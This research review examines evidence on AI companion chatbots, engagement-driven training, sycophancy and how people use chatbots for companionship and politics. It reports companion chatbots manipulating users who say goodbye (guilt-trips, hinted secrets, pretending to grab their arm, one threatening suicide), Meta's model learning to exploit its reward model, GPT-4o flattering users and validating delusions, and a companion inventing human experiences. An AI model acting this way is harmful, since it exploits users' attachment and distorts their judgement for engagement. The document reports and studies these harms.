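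The result is evidence against the idea that almost anyone would get addicted to a companion. It also shows why asking people what they intend to do is a poor substitute for observing what they do. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots increased people's stated interest in AI companionship, but they did not check whether participants later sought it out. Still, 9% is a lot for a product that these people had not asked for. At that rate, a company that persuaded a million people to try its app for three weeks would keep 90,000 of them.

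Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. It increased people's desire for someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but not after three. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. Loneliness did not predict how humanlike it seemed. These are correlations among 78 people, so they can't show that seeing a chatbot as humanlike causes the effects.

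Guingrich and Graziano also describe an earlier five-week trial with 149 people, in which those encouraged to talk to a chatbot about their feelings became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. That fits the other trials, in which many people became mildly attached after a month of short conversations but few formed strong habits.

### What a month of paid conversations leaves out

Paying participants hides whether they would have come back on their own, which matters most for engagement. All of these trials gave participants a daily task, and many would have lost money by skipping it. A trial built around ten-minute conversations will also rarely capture an enthusiastic user at home, who may talk for three hours.

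The volunteers also didn't choose their chatbot. If people get more out of AI support when they have chosen it, as Shi and colleagues found, these trials probably underestimate how attached real companion users become. The average participant's response may not predict that of someone who downloads a companion app after a divorce.

The trials lasted only a month, so they cannot show whether the warm versions would have stayed more engaging, or whether mild attachment grows into something stronger after a year. The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate it would have disappeared within another two or three weeks, but it could equally have levelled off and left them with a lasting lead.

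Rare harms are almost impossible to detect in groups this small. If a month with a warm chatbot caused a serious crisis in one person in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would most likely have no cases, but 900 million weekly users would have 90,000. Kirk and colleagues' trial was also safer than ordinary use, because the volunteers were adults and the researchers monitored their welfare and gave them a button to report harm.

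The published results don't show whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. Kirk and colleagues collected data on this but have kept the results for a separate paper. Each week, participants talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity.

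## Product tests: what happens when companies train for engagement

Companies can measure whether people come back to a chatbot when nobody pays them to, which the month-long trials could not. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of its chatbot and compares their behaviour with that of users who keep the old one. These tests often include tens of thousands of users, who have chosen the product themselves. But companies publish few of these tests, and they decide what to measure and which results to report.

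### Chai: picking the replies that keep people talking

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023 its chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that Chai Research had tuned on novels. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make the chatbot more engaging without retraining it. They trained a much smaller reward model on what users did after each reply, such as whether they answered or pressed a button to get a different one. The chatbot then generated four candidates for each reply and sent the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection.

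The gain in conversation length depended on how much feedback the reward model had learned from. One row of data was a reply, the conversation before it and a record of what the user did next. The researchers fitted this line:

gain in conversation length (%) = 11.4 × log₁₀(rows) − 50.3

With 1 million rows, the line predicts conversations 18.1% longer than without a reward model (11.4 × 6 − 50.3). With 10 million rows, it predicts 29.5%, so ten times as much data adds 11.4 percentage points. At 24 million rows, the most the researchers tried, the line predicts about 34%, but the measured gain was about 50%. By then they had also given the reward model more of each conversation and tuned its other settings, which added about 14 points. Another 11 points would take 240 million rows, which is a lot for a start-up but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

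Across all the tests, the largest gain in conversation length was about 70%. The paper's summary says this "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention, the share of new users still using the app 30 days later, but the two figures come from different tests. In the retention test, which gave each version at least 10,000 new users, the version with the best retention made conversations only 16.8% longer.

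| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users normally came back on day 30, a 30% rise would mean 13. The replies that prolong a conversation also seem to differ somewhat from those that bring people back. In the table, avoiding replies that users disliked hardly lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in retention.

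The researchers also tried Pygmalion, which other developers had tuned differently from the same base model, GPT-J. Without a reward model, its conversations were 16.4% longer than those of Chai's own version. Adding the reward model to Chai's version made conversations 36.9% longer, and combining it with Pygmalion made them 54.3% longer, so the gains from tuning and selection roughly added up.

Chai's gains may be hard to repeat with current models. GPT-J often wrote dull or confused replies, so there was a lot to gain from throwing out the worst ones. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that selecting among replies improved persuasion much more for small open models than for commercial ones. Chai's paper is also a rough draft, with the letter X in place of a few results.

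### Meta's repeated cycle

Meta has published a much more detailed account of training for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and produced 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

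Each version went through the same cycle. Meta collected conversations with the current version, filtered them for privacy and safety, and took a varied sample in which no character made up more than 3%. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta trained reward models on these choices, and also trained smaller models to predict what users would do, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. It then generated several replies to each sampled message, kept the highest-scoring ones and trained the chatbot to imitate them. A further round of training directly rewarded the chatbot for high scores. Finally, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of users in each group, and began again with conversations from the new version.

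The tests measured two things. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters at all. Depth is the total amount of engagement, such as messages sent, per user who engaged at least once. The change in each is:

lift (%) = 100 × (new version's average ÷ old version's average − 1)

If users of the old version talked to a character on an average of one of the seven days, an 8.8% increase in breadth would raise that average to 1.09 days.

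| Version | Lift in breadth, % (95% interval) | Lift in depth, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.38 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9 | 1.73 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10 | 2.09 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 | 4.47 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
| 12 | 0.05 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| 13 | 2.12 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
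| 15 (March 2025) | 0.41 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. That is true of breadth and depth separately, but the exception is different for each. Version 8 had a slightly negative estimate for breadth, and version 12 had a negative estimate for depth. Four versions clearly raised both.

If the changes had all lasted and compounded, breadth would have grown by about 21% over the eight versions and depth by about 74%. The tests can't confirm this, because each compared a new version with the current one for only a week. Nie and colleagues report a strong upward trend in total engagement but caution that the model updates were not the only cause.

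Version 12 shows how a reward model's mistakes can limit what selection achieves. On real users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. On Meta's internal conversations the rate was 43.7%, and live users engaged less deeply. The chatbot had apparently learned to produce replies that the reward model overrated. Meta then aimed to keep this rate below 65%, although version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth.

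### What else Meta changed

The model became more engaging without becoming generally more capable. Version 7 scored below the standard Llama model on all eight of the paper's tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. From version 8 to version 14, when the gains in engagement were largest, the model's score on a broad knowledge test rose from 83.2% to 84.5%, while its score on one coding test fell from 70.0% to 55.8%.

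But Meta changed more than the chatbot's conversational style. Version 9 could create images on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole update did. Version 10 began sending images unprompted. Later versions refused fewer harmless requests (down from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15, according to the paper's full results) and were much more likely to answer Spanish speakers in Spanish. Some of the example replies also came from a larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters, so the chatbot may have learned some things from a more capable model.

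A smaller test better isolates the effect of tuning. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on messages from recent conversations and the other on messages from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent messages had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth. A company with a constant supply of recent conversations can therefore increase engagement without a new base model or new features.

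A seven-day test measures neither wellbeing nor lasting use. People may talk more to a new version because it is new, and Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a warm chatbot shrank over a month. Chai, however, found that the retention advantage of its reward models kept growing throughout the 30 days. Nobody has published a test of this kind that lasted a year, or one in which users were also asked whether their lives had improved.

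### Replies to a goodbye

An operator can also try to keep people talking when they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in data from three chatbots included a farewell, and that farewells were more common in long conversations. An operator can therefore use farewells to detect when some of its keenest users are about to stop.

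The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion app's chatbot and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times for each of six apps and classified the replies to the goodbyes by hand. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of these replies were manipulative, but the rate varied widely: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

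The audit can't show why the apps differ. A company might have asked for clingy replies or rewarded them in training, or its model might have learned them from romantic fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its developer had openly trained for longer conversations, so training for engagement doesn't always lead to guilt-tripping.

To test whether these replies work, the researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

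| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

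All five replies kept people in the conversation longer. The most effective one added about three messages and 82 seconds. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, a ratio that is so high because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote back.

People's survey answers suggest that curiosity kept them talking when the chatbot hinted at a secret, and that anger led some to write back when it was pushy. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people replied. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it, sometimes even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

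The needy and coercive replies caused the strongest backlash. They greatly increased people's intention to quit the app and warn others about it, and made people more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint at a secret kept people talking the longest and had none of these effects. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. But participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they may have noticed it without minding much. A company that tested many replies and watched for complaints would probably choose one like the hint.

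Hints at a secret also worked equally well whether people had already talked to the companion for 5 minutes or 15, so the hints don't seem to need an established bond. De Freitas's prediction that attachment strengthens guilt appeals remains untested, because this experiment used only the hint and compared two short conversations. Whether people come back the next day matters more to a company than 82 seconds, but none of the experiments followed them long enough to find out.

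### The update that passed its tests

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a successful product test can mislead a company. In an A/B test before the launch, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. It also did well on the company's standard evaluations. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response.

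About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the chatbot praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

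The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably only part of the cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its early assessment, the company said that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

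Meta had the same problem with ratings. Nie and colleagues noticed that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanked them or wished them good night. A model trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore learned to favour flattery. Meta stopped rewarding the chatbot directly for these predictions, but kept using them to help choose example replies.

OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

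### Why people prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models, when asked for advice, endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The models were also tested on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

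In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. After eight rounds of conversation, the people who had talked to it were 1.03 points more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

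In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that people nevertheless rated this chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers call this a perverse incentive, because the behaviour that distorts people's judgement also makes them want to return.

In a related experiment with written scenarios, a warm, humanlike style changed people's judgements no more than a neutral, machine-like one. Whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference either. Agreement can apparently affect how people see a conflict even when the chatbot isn't warm, which helps to interpret the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where warmth and sycophancy rose together.

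People still prefer sycophantic chatbots when they can compare alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

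The other 45% preferred one of the other chatbots, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely to value its objectivity. If a company gives everyone the most popular version, these people get flattery they didn't want. Letting users choose a personality, which OpenAI said it was working on, would suit them better, but most other users would presumably still choose the flattering version.

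### When engagement reflects value

A company could reply that people come back to a chatbot because it is useful or fun, and the product tests partly support this. Spanish speakers who start getting answers in Spanish will probably talk more because the chatbot is more useful to them. At Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. A reward model that learned to avoid one-star replies lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while one that aimed for four stars, the top rating, lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could be chance. Much of Chai's gain may therefore have come from removing bad replies rather than finding highly engaging ones.

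But engagement also rises when a chatbot withholds a secret at the end of a conversation or tells someone they were right to shout at their sister. In an A/B test that counts messages, all of these changes would look like improvements. Retention is a better measure than conversation length because people are less likely to return to a chatbot that merely delayed them. Still, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to return to the chatbot that had made them worse at judging their own behaviour.

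Whether flattery drives users away depends on the kind of flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less when they found it fawning and more when they found it excited about what they said. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. These are correlations, but they suggest that a chatbot can agree with everything users say and keep their trust as long as it doesn't fawn.

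Users' comments are similarly mixed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concerns in 9.5% of them, for example that constant validation could encourage people to cut off friends and family. Only 1.3% mentioned a loss of trust. Other users valued the support, and some compared it to a technique therapists use.

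The April 2025 episode doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI didn't disclose whether people used ChatGPT more or less while the update was live. The people who complained may have been a minority, and some users later grieved when the company withdrew GPT-4o altogether.

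## Usage records and population surveys: how many people, how often

Product tests show how a new version of a chatbot changes people's behaviour, but not how many people turn to chatbots for companionship or political advice, or how often. Companies can count this in their own records, and researchers can ask users or look through chats that users share. Companionship looks rare in company records but common in studies that count users, and both findings can be right.

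### Personal conversations with ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. They sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. The user count is somewhat too high because some people have more than one account.

The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context for each. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play another 0.4%.

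These shares are small, but users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million. On average, each weekly user sent one such message every two weeks, though some surely sent dozens and many sent none.

The categories don't match companionship use exactly. Someone who asks how to split the rent with a partner wants advice rather than company, while a lonely person may chat about football for company. The model also had to choose a single category, so a request for help with a letter to an estranged brother could count as personal writing even if the user went on to talk about the quarrel.

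The sample also left out deleted conversations and people who gave their age as under 18, had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, or weren't logged in. If people are more likely to delete intimate conversations, or to opt out before having them, 1.9% is too low. The figure covers minors only if they didn't give their real age.

Other sources suggest that companionship and role-play are much more common. Chatterji and colleagues mention a 2025 analysis that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Its author collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people who write publicly about their chatbot are probably not typical users. Sexual role-play was the second most common use in the million ChatGPT logs that Pataranutaporn and Mahari cite, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.4% for all games and role play.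 Those logs probably came from a different mix of users.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, also found that emotional use of ChatGPT was uncommon. Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated methods to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional connections developed mainly among a small group of people who used the voice feature heavily, according to The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds*.

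When Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a chatbot by text or voice for a month, voice had no significant effect on emotional dependence. Any link between voice use and attachment may exist because people who want company prefer to talk aloud.

### Counting people instead of conversations

Studies that count users find far more companionship. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) classified the role ChatGPT played in each of its participants' exchanges over time. The share of participants who used it as a companion at least once rose from around 40% after May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Most of this companion use was spoken, and only 13.7% was through text or other non-audio interfaces.

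In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 92.9% of the participants who shared their chat histories had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. These participants were volunteers in a study of AI companions, so the percentage among the general public could be very different.

A small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. Suppose 100 people have 50 chats each, or 5,000 in total, and 33 of them each use three of their chats for support. Those 99 chats are about 2% of the total. A company that counts conversations would report 2%, while a survey of whether people have ever used a chatbot for support would report 33%.

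The 2% figure alone can't show how many people are involved. Two people who used the chatbot for nothing else could account for all 99 supportive chats, or 99 people could have one each. If supportive chats were spread at random, the expected share of people with at least one would be:

share of people = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of chats that are supportive and n is the number of chats per person. With p = 0.02 and n = 50, 64% of people would have at least one supportive chat. That percentage also depends on how long researchers count. If people had ten chats a week, it would be 18% after one week and 64% after five.

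In real conversations, a topic comes up among fewer people than it would if mentions were spread at random. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the stealth group had 92,308 conversations, about 65 per person, and the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them. If the mentions had been spread at random, 89% of people would have seen at least one, but only 60% did. Some people often talked about money and work, and others hardly ever did.

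The same number of supportive conversations can pose different risks depending on how they are spread across users. If a third of users occasionally ask a chatbot for comfort, most of them probably have other people to turn to, whereas 2% of users having the same number of conversations between them may depend on it heavily. A company could show which is happening by publishing how many users have no supportive conversations in a month, how many have one or two, and how many have dozens.

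The wording of a survey also affects how many people it counts as using chatbots for companionship. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, 46.8% of those whose main reason for using a chatbot was not companionship still described their relationship with it in terms related to companionship. A survey that asked only for the main reason would miss these people, while one that counted any friendly description would include people who merely call their chatbot a helpful buddy.

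### Political questions

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, search for information with them. The survey doesn't show how many people ask about politics, because "information" could include anything from a candidate's record to a pharmacy's opening hours.

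Anthropic's records are more specific. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the company analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). Its later post, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), gives figures for Election Day. The table compares them with two other analyses of American conversations with Claude.

| Period | What the analysis counted | Share of conversations |
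|---|---|---|
| Around the November 2024 election | Related to the election | Under 1% |
| April and May 2026 | Mainly about politics or public records | About 0.5% |
| A single week, reported in mid-October 2026 | Touched on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Same week | Specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Same week | Asked whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day 2026 | Touched on politics | About 10% |
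| Election Day 2026 | Specifically about elections or voting | More than 5% |

The 2024 figure comes from Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024). The figure for April and May comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which analyzes data that Anthropic released publicly.

Free Systems put politics at 0.5% of conversations, and Anthropic put it at 5.75% a few months later. The approaching election may explain a little of the difference, but the main reason is probably that they defined political conversations differently. Free Systems used data that listed each conversation under its main topic, and politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Anthropic counted any conversation that touched on politics, policy or social issues, such as a student's essay on housing or a question about a government service.

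Estimates for rare categories are also sensitive to classifier mistakes. Suppose 0.01% of the conversations in a sample of 250,000, or 25, asked how to vote. If the classifier also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the others, it would flag about 275 in total, or 0.11%, which is eleven times the true share. It could also miss people who ask indirectly, for example by describing their values and asking which candidate fits them best.

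As a rough check, only 3% of the political conversations in Free Systems' data ended in advice or a recommendation, or 0.015% of all conversations. The two measures differ because political advice can be about something other than voting, but both suggest that few people were asking Claude for a political recommendation at the time.

Elections seem to increase political use. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held them later. The political share of use rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% in the May states and barely changed in the others, so the primaries probably caused an increase of about 20%. Eight states is a small sample, but only two of the 210 topics in this comparison rose more.

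The rise before the general election was much larger. The share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high on Election Day as in the week Anthropic had analysed earlier. It was also far above the 2024 level, although that compares one peak day with a longer period. The surge came when people were about to act on what they learned, though a single day's surge doesn't mean most users regularly discuss politics.

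Anthropic found that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Chatbots could probably have the most influence in these contests, because many voters have no firm opinion and have seen little campaigning. A commenter on Free Systems' article argued that voters tend to ask about things they are unsure of, so the answers may affect them more than information they didn't ask for.

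Reporters have found voters who went further and asked chatbots for help deciding how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Taylor, a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) covers voters who asked AI to research their ballots and even choose for them. McQue reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong.

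Such stories can't show how common the practice is, since journalists look for people who do it. But Taylor's story is an example of a kind of influence that Velez and colleagues didn't test, because she raised the subject herself and wanted advice on achieving a goal she already had.

A small share of conversations can also matter when the total is large. Free Systems notes that Facebook's executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what people saw in their feeds, but the debate over the company's effect on elections continued.

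### Growth in use

ChatGPT use has probably grown much faster than the effect of a single conversation. According to Chatterji and colleagues, daily messages rose nearly sixfold, from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. Messages unrelated to work grew eightfold, and their share of the total rose from 53% to 73%.

The shift towards personal use seems to have continued. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports, based on 100,000 conversations, that the share of work messages fell steadily until December 2025. For early 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says only that the balance between work and other uses followed past trends.

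Non-work use includes requests with no emotional content, such as asking for a recipe. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated series, also excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and some work may have moved to these. When programmers move their work from ChatGPT to Codex, the non-work share of ChatGPT messages rises even if nobody sends more non-work messages. But this can't explain the eightfold increase in the number of non-work messages.

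People also use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Chatterji and colleagues saw a similar pattern in every group of users, regardless of when they joined. They attribute it partly to better models and partly to people gradually finding new uses for existing capabilities. The second cause would increase use even without new models, but the records don't show how much of the growth it explains.

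More use doesn't necessarily mean more influence, because growth can come from requests, such as those for recipes, that give the chatbot no new chance to change someone's politics. If relationships and personal reflection had stayed at 1.9% of messages, those messages would have risen in a year from about 9 million a day to 50 million, giving ChatGPT many more chances to affect how people see a partner or a quarrel. But the records don't include what users believed before and after, or a comparison group that didn't use the chatbot.

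Outsiders can rarely investigate further, because companies control the data and choose which results to publish. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR pursue their own questions, each using about 250,000 conversations from its chatbot or its coding tool. The company believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. The researchers still had to use Anthropic's analysis tool, which is meant to protect users' privacy.

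## Follow-up surveys, interviews and case reports

Usage records show how many people talk to chatbots for company, but not what happens to those who keep doing it. Researchers studying people who are already attached to a chatbot rely on volunteers, support groups and donated chat logs, so the people they reach may not be typical.

### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, friends and partners. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 331 (three-quarters) were still using chatbots. In the trial that compared Replika with word games, only 9% of participants were still chatting four weeks after the payments ended. But half of the Character.AI users had already been on the app for over a year when the study began, so many people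 who tire of it quickly had probably already left.

People who used the app most intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. They also tended to confide in it more and use it more for companionship. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with chatbots as at least partly companionship rose from 173 to 217.

Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. But people who were heavy users at follow-up had slightly lower wellbeing than their earlier answers would predict, and they spent less time with other people. To estimate how much of the link runs through human contact, the researchers multiplied two associations, both in standard deviations:

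link through human contact = (chatbot use with time spent with people) × (time spent with people with wellbeing) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If two people are otherwise alike but one uses chatbots a standard deviation more intensively, that person's wellbeing would be only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced human contact. Zhang and colleagues say that reduced contact mainly explains the link between companion use and wellbeing, but the part it doesn't explain was larger, at −0.06, although that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They also asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell before or after chatbot use rose.

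Losing 63% of the participants could have distorted these results. They were lost mainly because about 60% of the original group had left Prolific, the recruitment site. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which uses each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning, then adjusts the later analysis for it. This can't fully correct for events after the first survey, such as someone leaving because they fell ill or met a partner. The researchers counted the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots as having zero use, and got similar results when they excluded these people.

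### Which came first?

A man might move to a new city after a divorce, know nobody there and start talking to a companion chatbot every evening. A survey a year later would record him as a lonely heavy user. It would record the same of a student who had plenty of friends but gradually stopped seeing them because she preferred her chatbot. The student's chatbot use made her lonely, whereas the man turned to a chatbot because he was already lonely. Mistaking his case for hers is called reverse causation.

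*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 of the 149 people from the five-week trial of emotional conversations that Guingrich and Graziano describe. It measured their loneliness twice, 14 months apart, and the follow-up also asked about problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. Loneliness at the beginning had almost no correlation with later problematic use (0.03), but loneliness at follow-up was correlated with it (0.29).

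If lonely people were simply more likely to develop a problem, the first correlation should have been higher. Its low value counts somewhat against reverse causation but doesn't rule it out. The divorced man would fit the same pattern if he wasn't lonely when the study began. And with only 114 people, the true value of the first correlation could be as high as about 0.2.

People's reasons for using AI were a better early sign of problematic use. Those who reported stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones, had more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings seemed to explain more of this link than how often people used it. But the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the two overlap because turning to AI to relieve anxiety is one sign of problematic use.

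Only seven of the 114 participants scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale, so the study provides little evidence about severe cases. A year later, the people assigned to emotional conversations were doing no worse than the others, which suggests that five weeks of assigned use rarely leads to a lasting problem.

### Companions that ask for care

Chat excerpts can show what a companion writes to keep someone attached, which surveys can't. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 of them shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps, while others had formed the relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

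Several companion chatbots expressed needs that only the user could meet. One woman said hers repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and wouldn't accept it when she swore that she did. When a student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately began to reassure it, showing the caregiving urge that De Freitas expected companions to exploit.

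Some companions also resisted when users tried to leave. A woman who decided to delete her app after an exam said the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another tried to break up with a possessive companion, which threatened suicide. The threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. A third user's companion would block her during arguments, and she used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more.

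Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to retain users. The message limit is clearly a product decision, but the interviews can't show who or what produced the rest. For example, another user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a mentally ill character from a book, so the model may have been playing that role.

Some people in the same interviews found their companions comforting. An autistic man whose family didn't understand him felt that his companion did, and considered it worth $40 because it helped his mental health. A woman travelling alone sent her companion a photo, and it recommended a nearby restaurant where it claimed to have eaten. She knew it had made that up, but she stopped feeling lonely. The researchers worry about some of the behaviour that produced these benefits, such as chatbots claiming to have had human experiences.

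### From reliance to overreliance

Relying on a chatbot for comfort isn't necessarily harmful. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces someone's independence. They looked for signs of it in 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing histories that were purely role play.

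At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The most widespread sign was treating the chatbot as a real companion, followed by sharing details of one's private life. Many people do both without coming to harm. More worrying signs were rare. In five histories, for example, the user said they didn't need to talk to anyone else. Just five histories contained 61% of all the messages with signs of overreliance, so averages hide a few very intense relationships.

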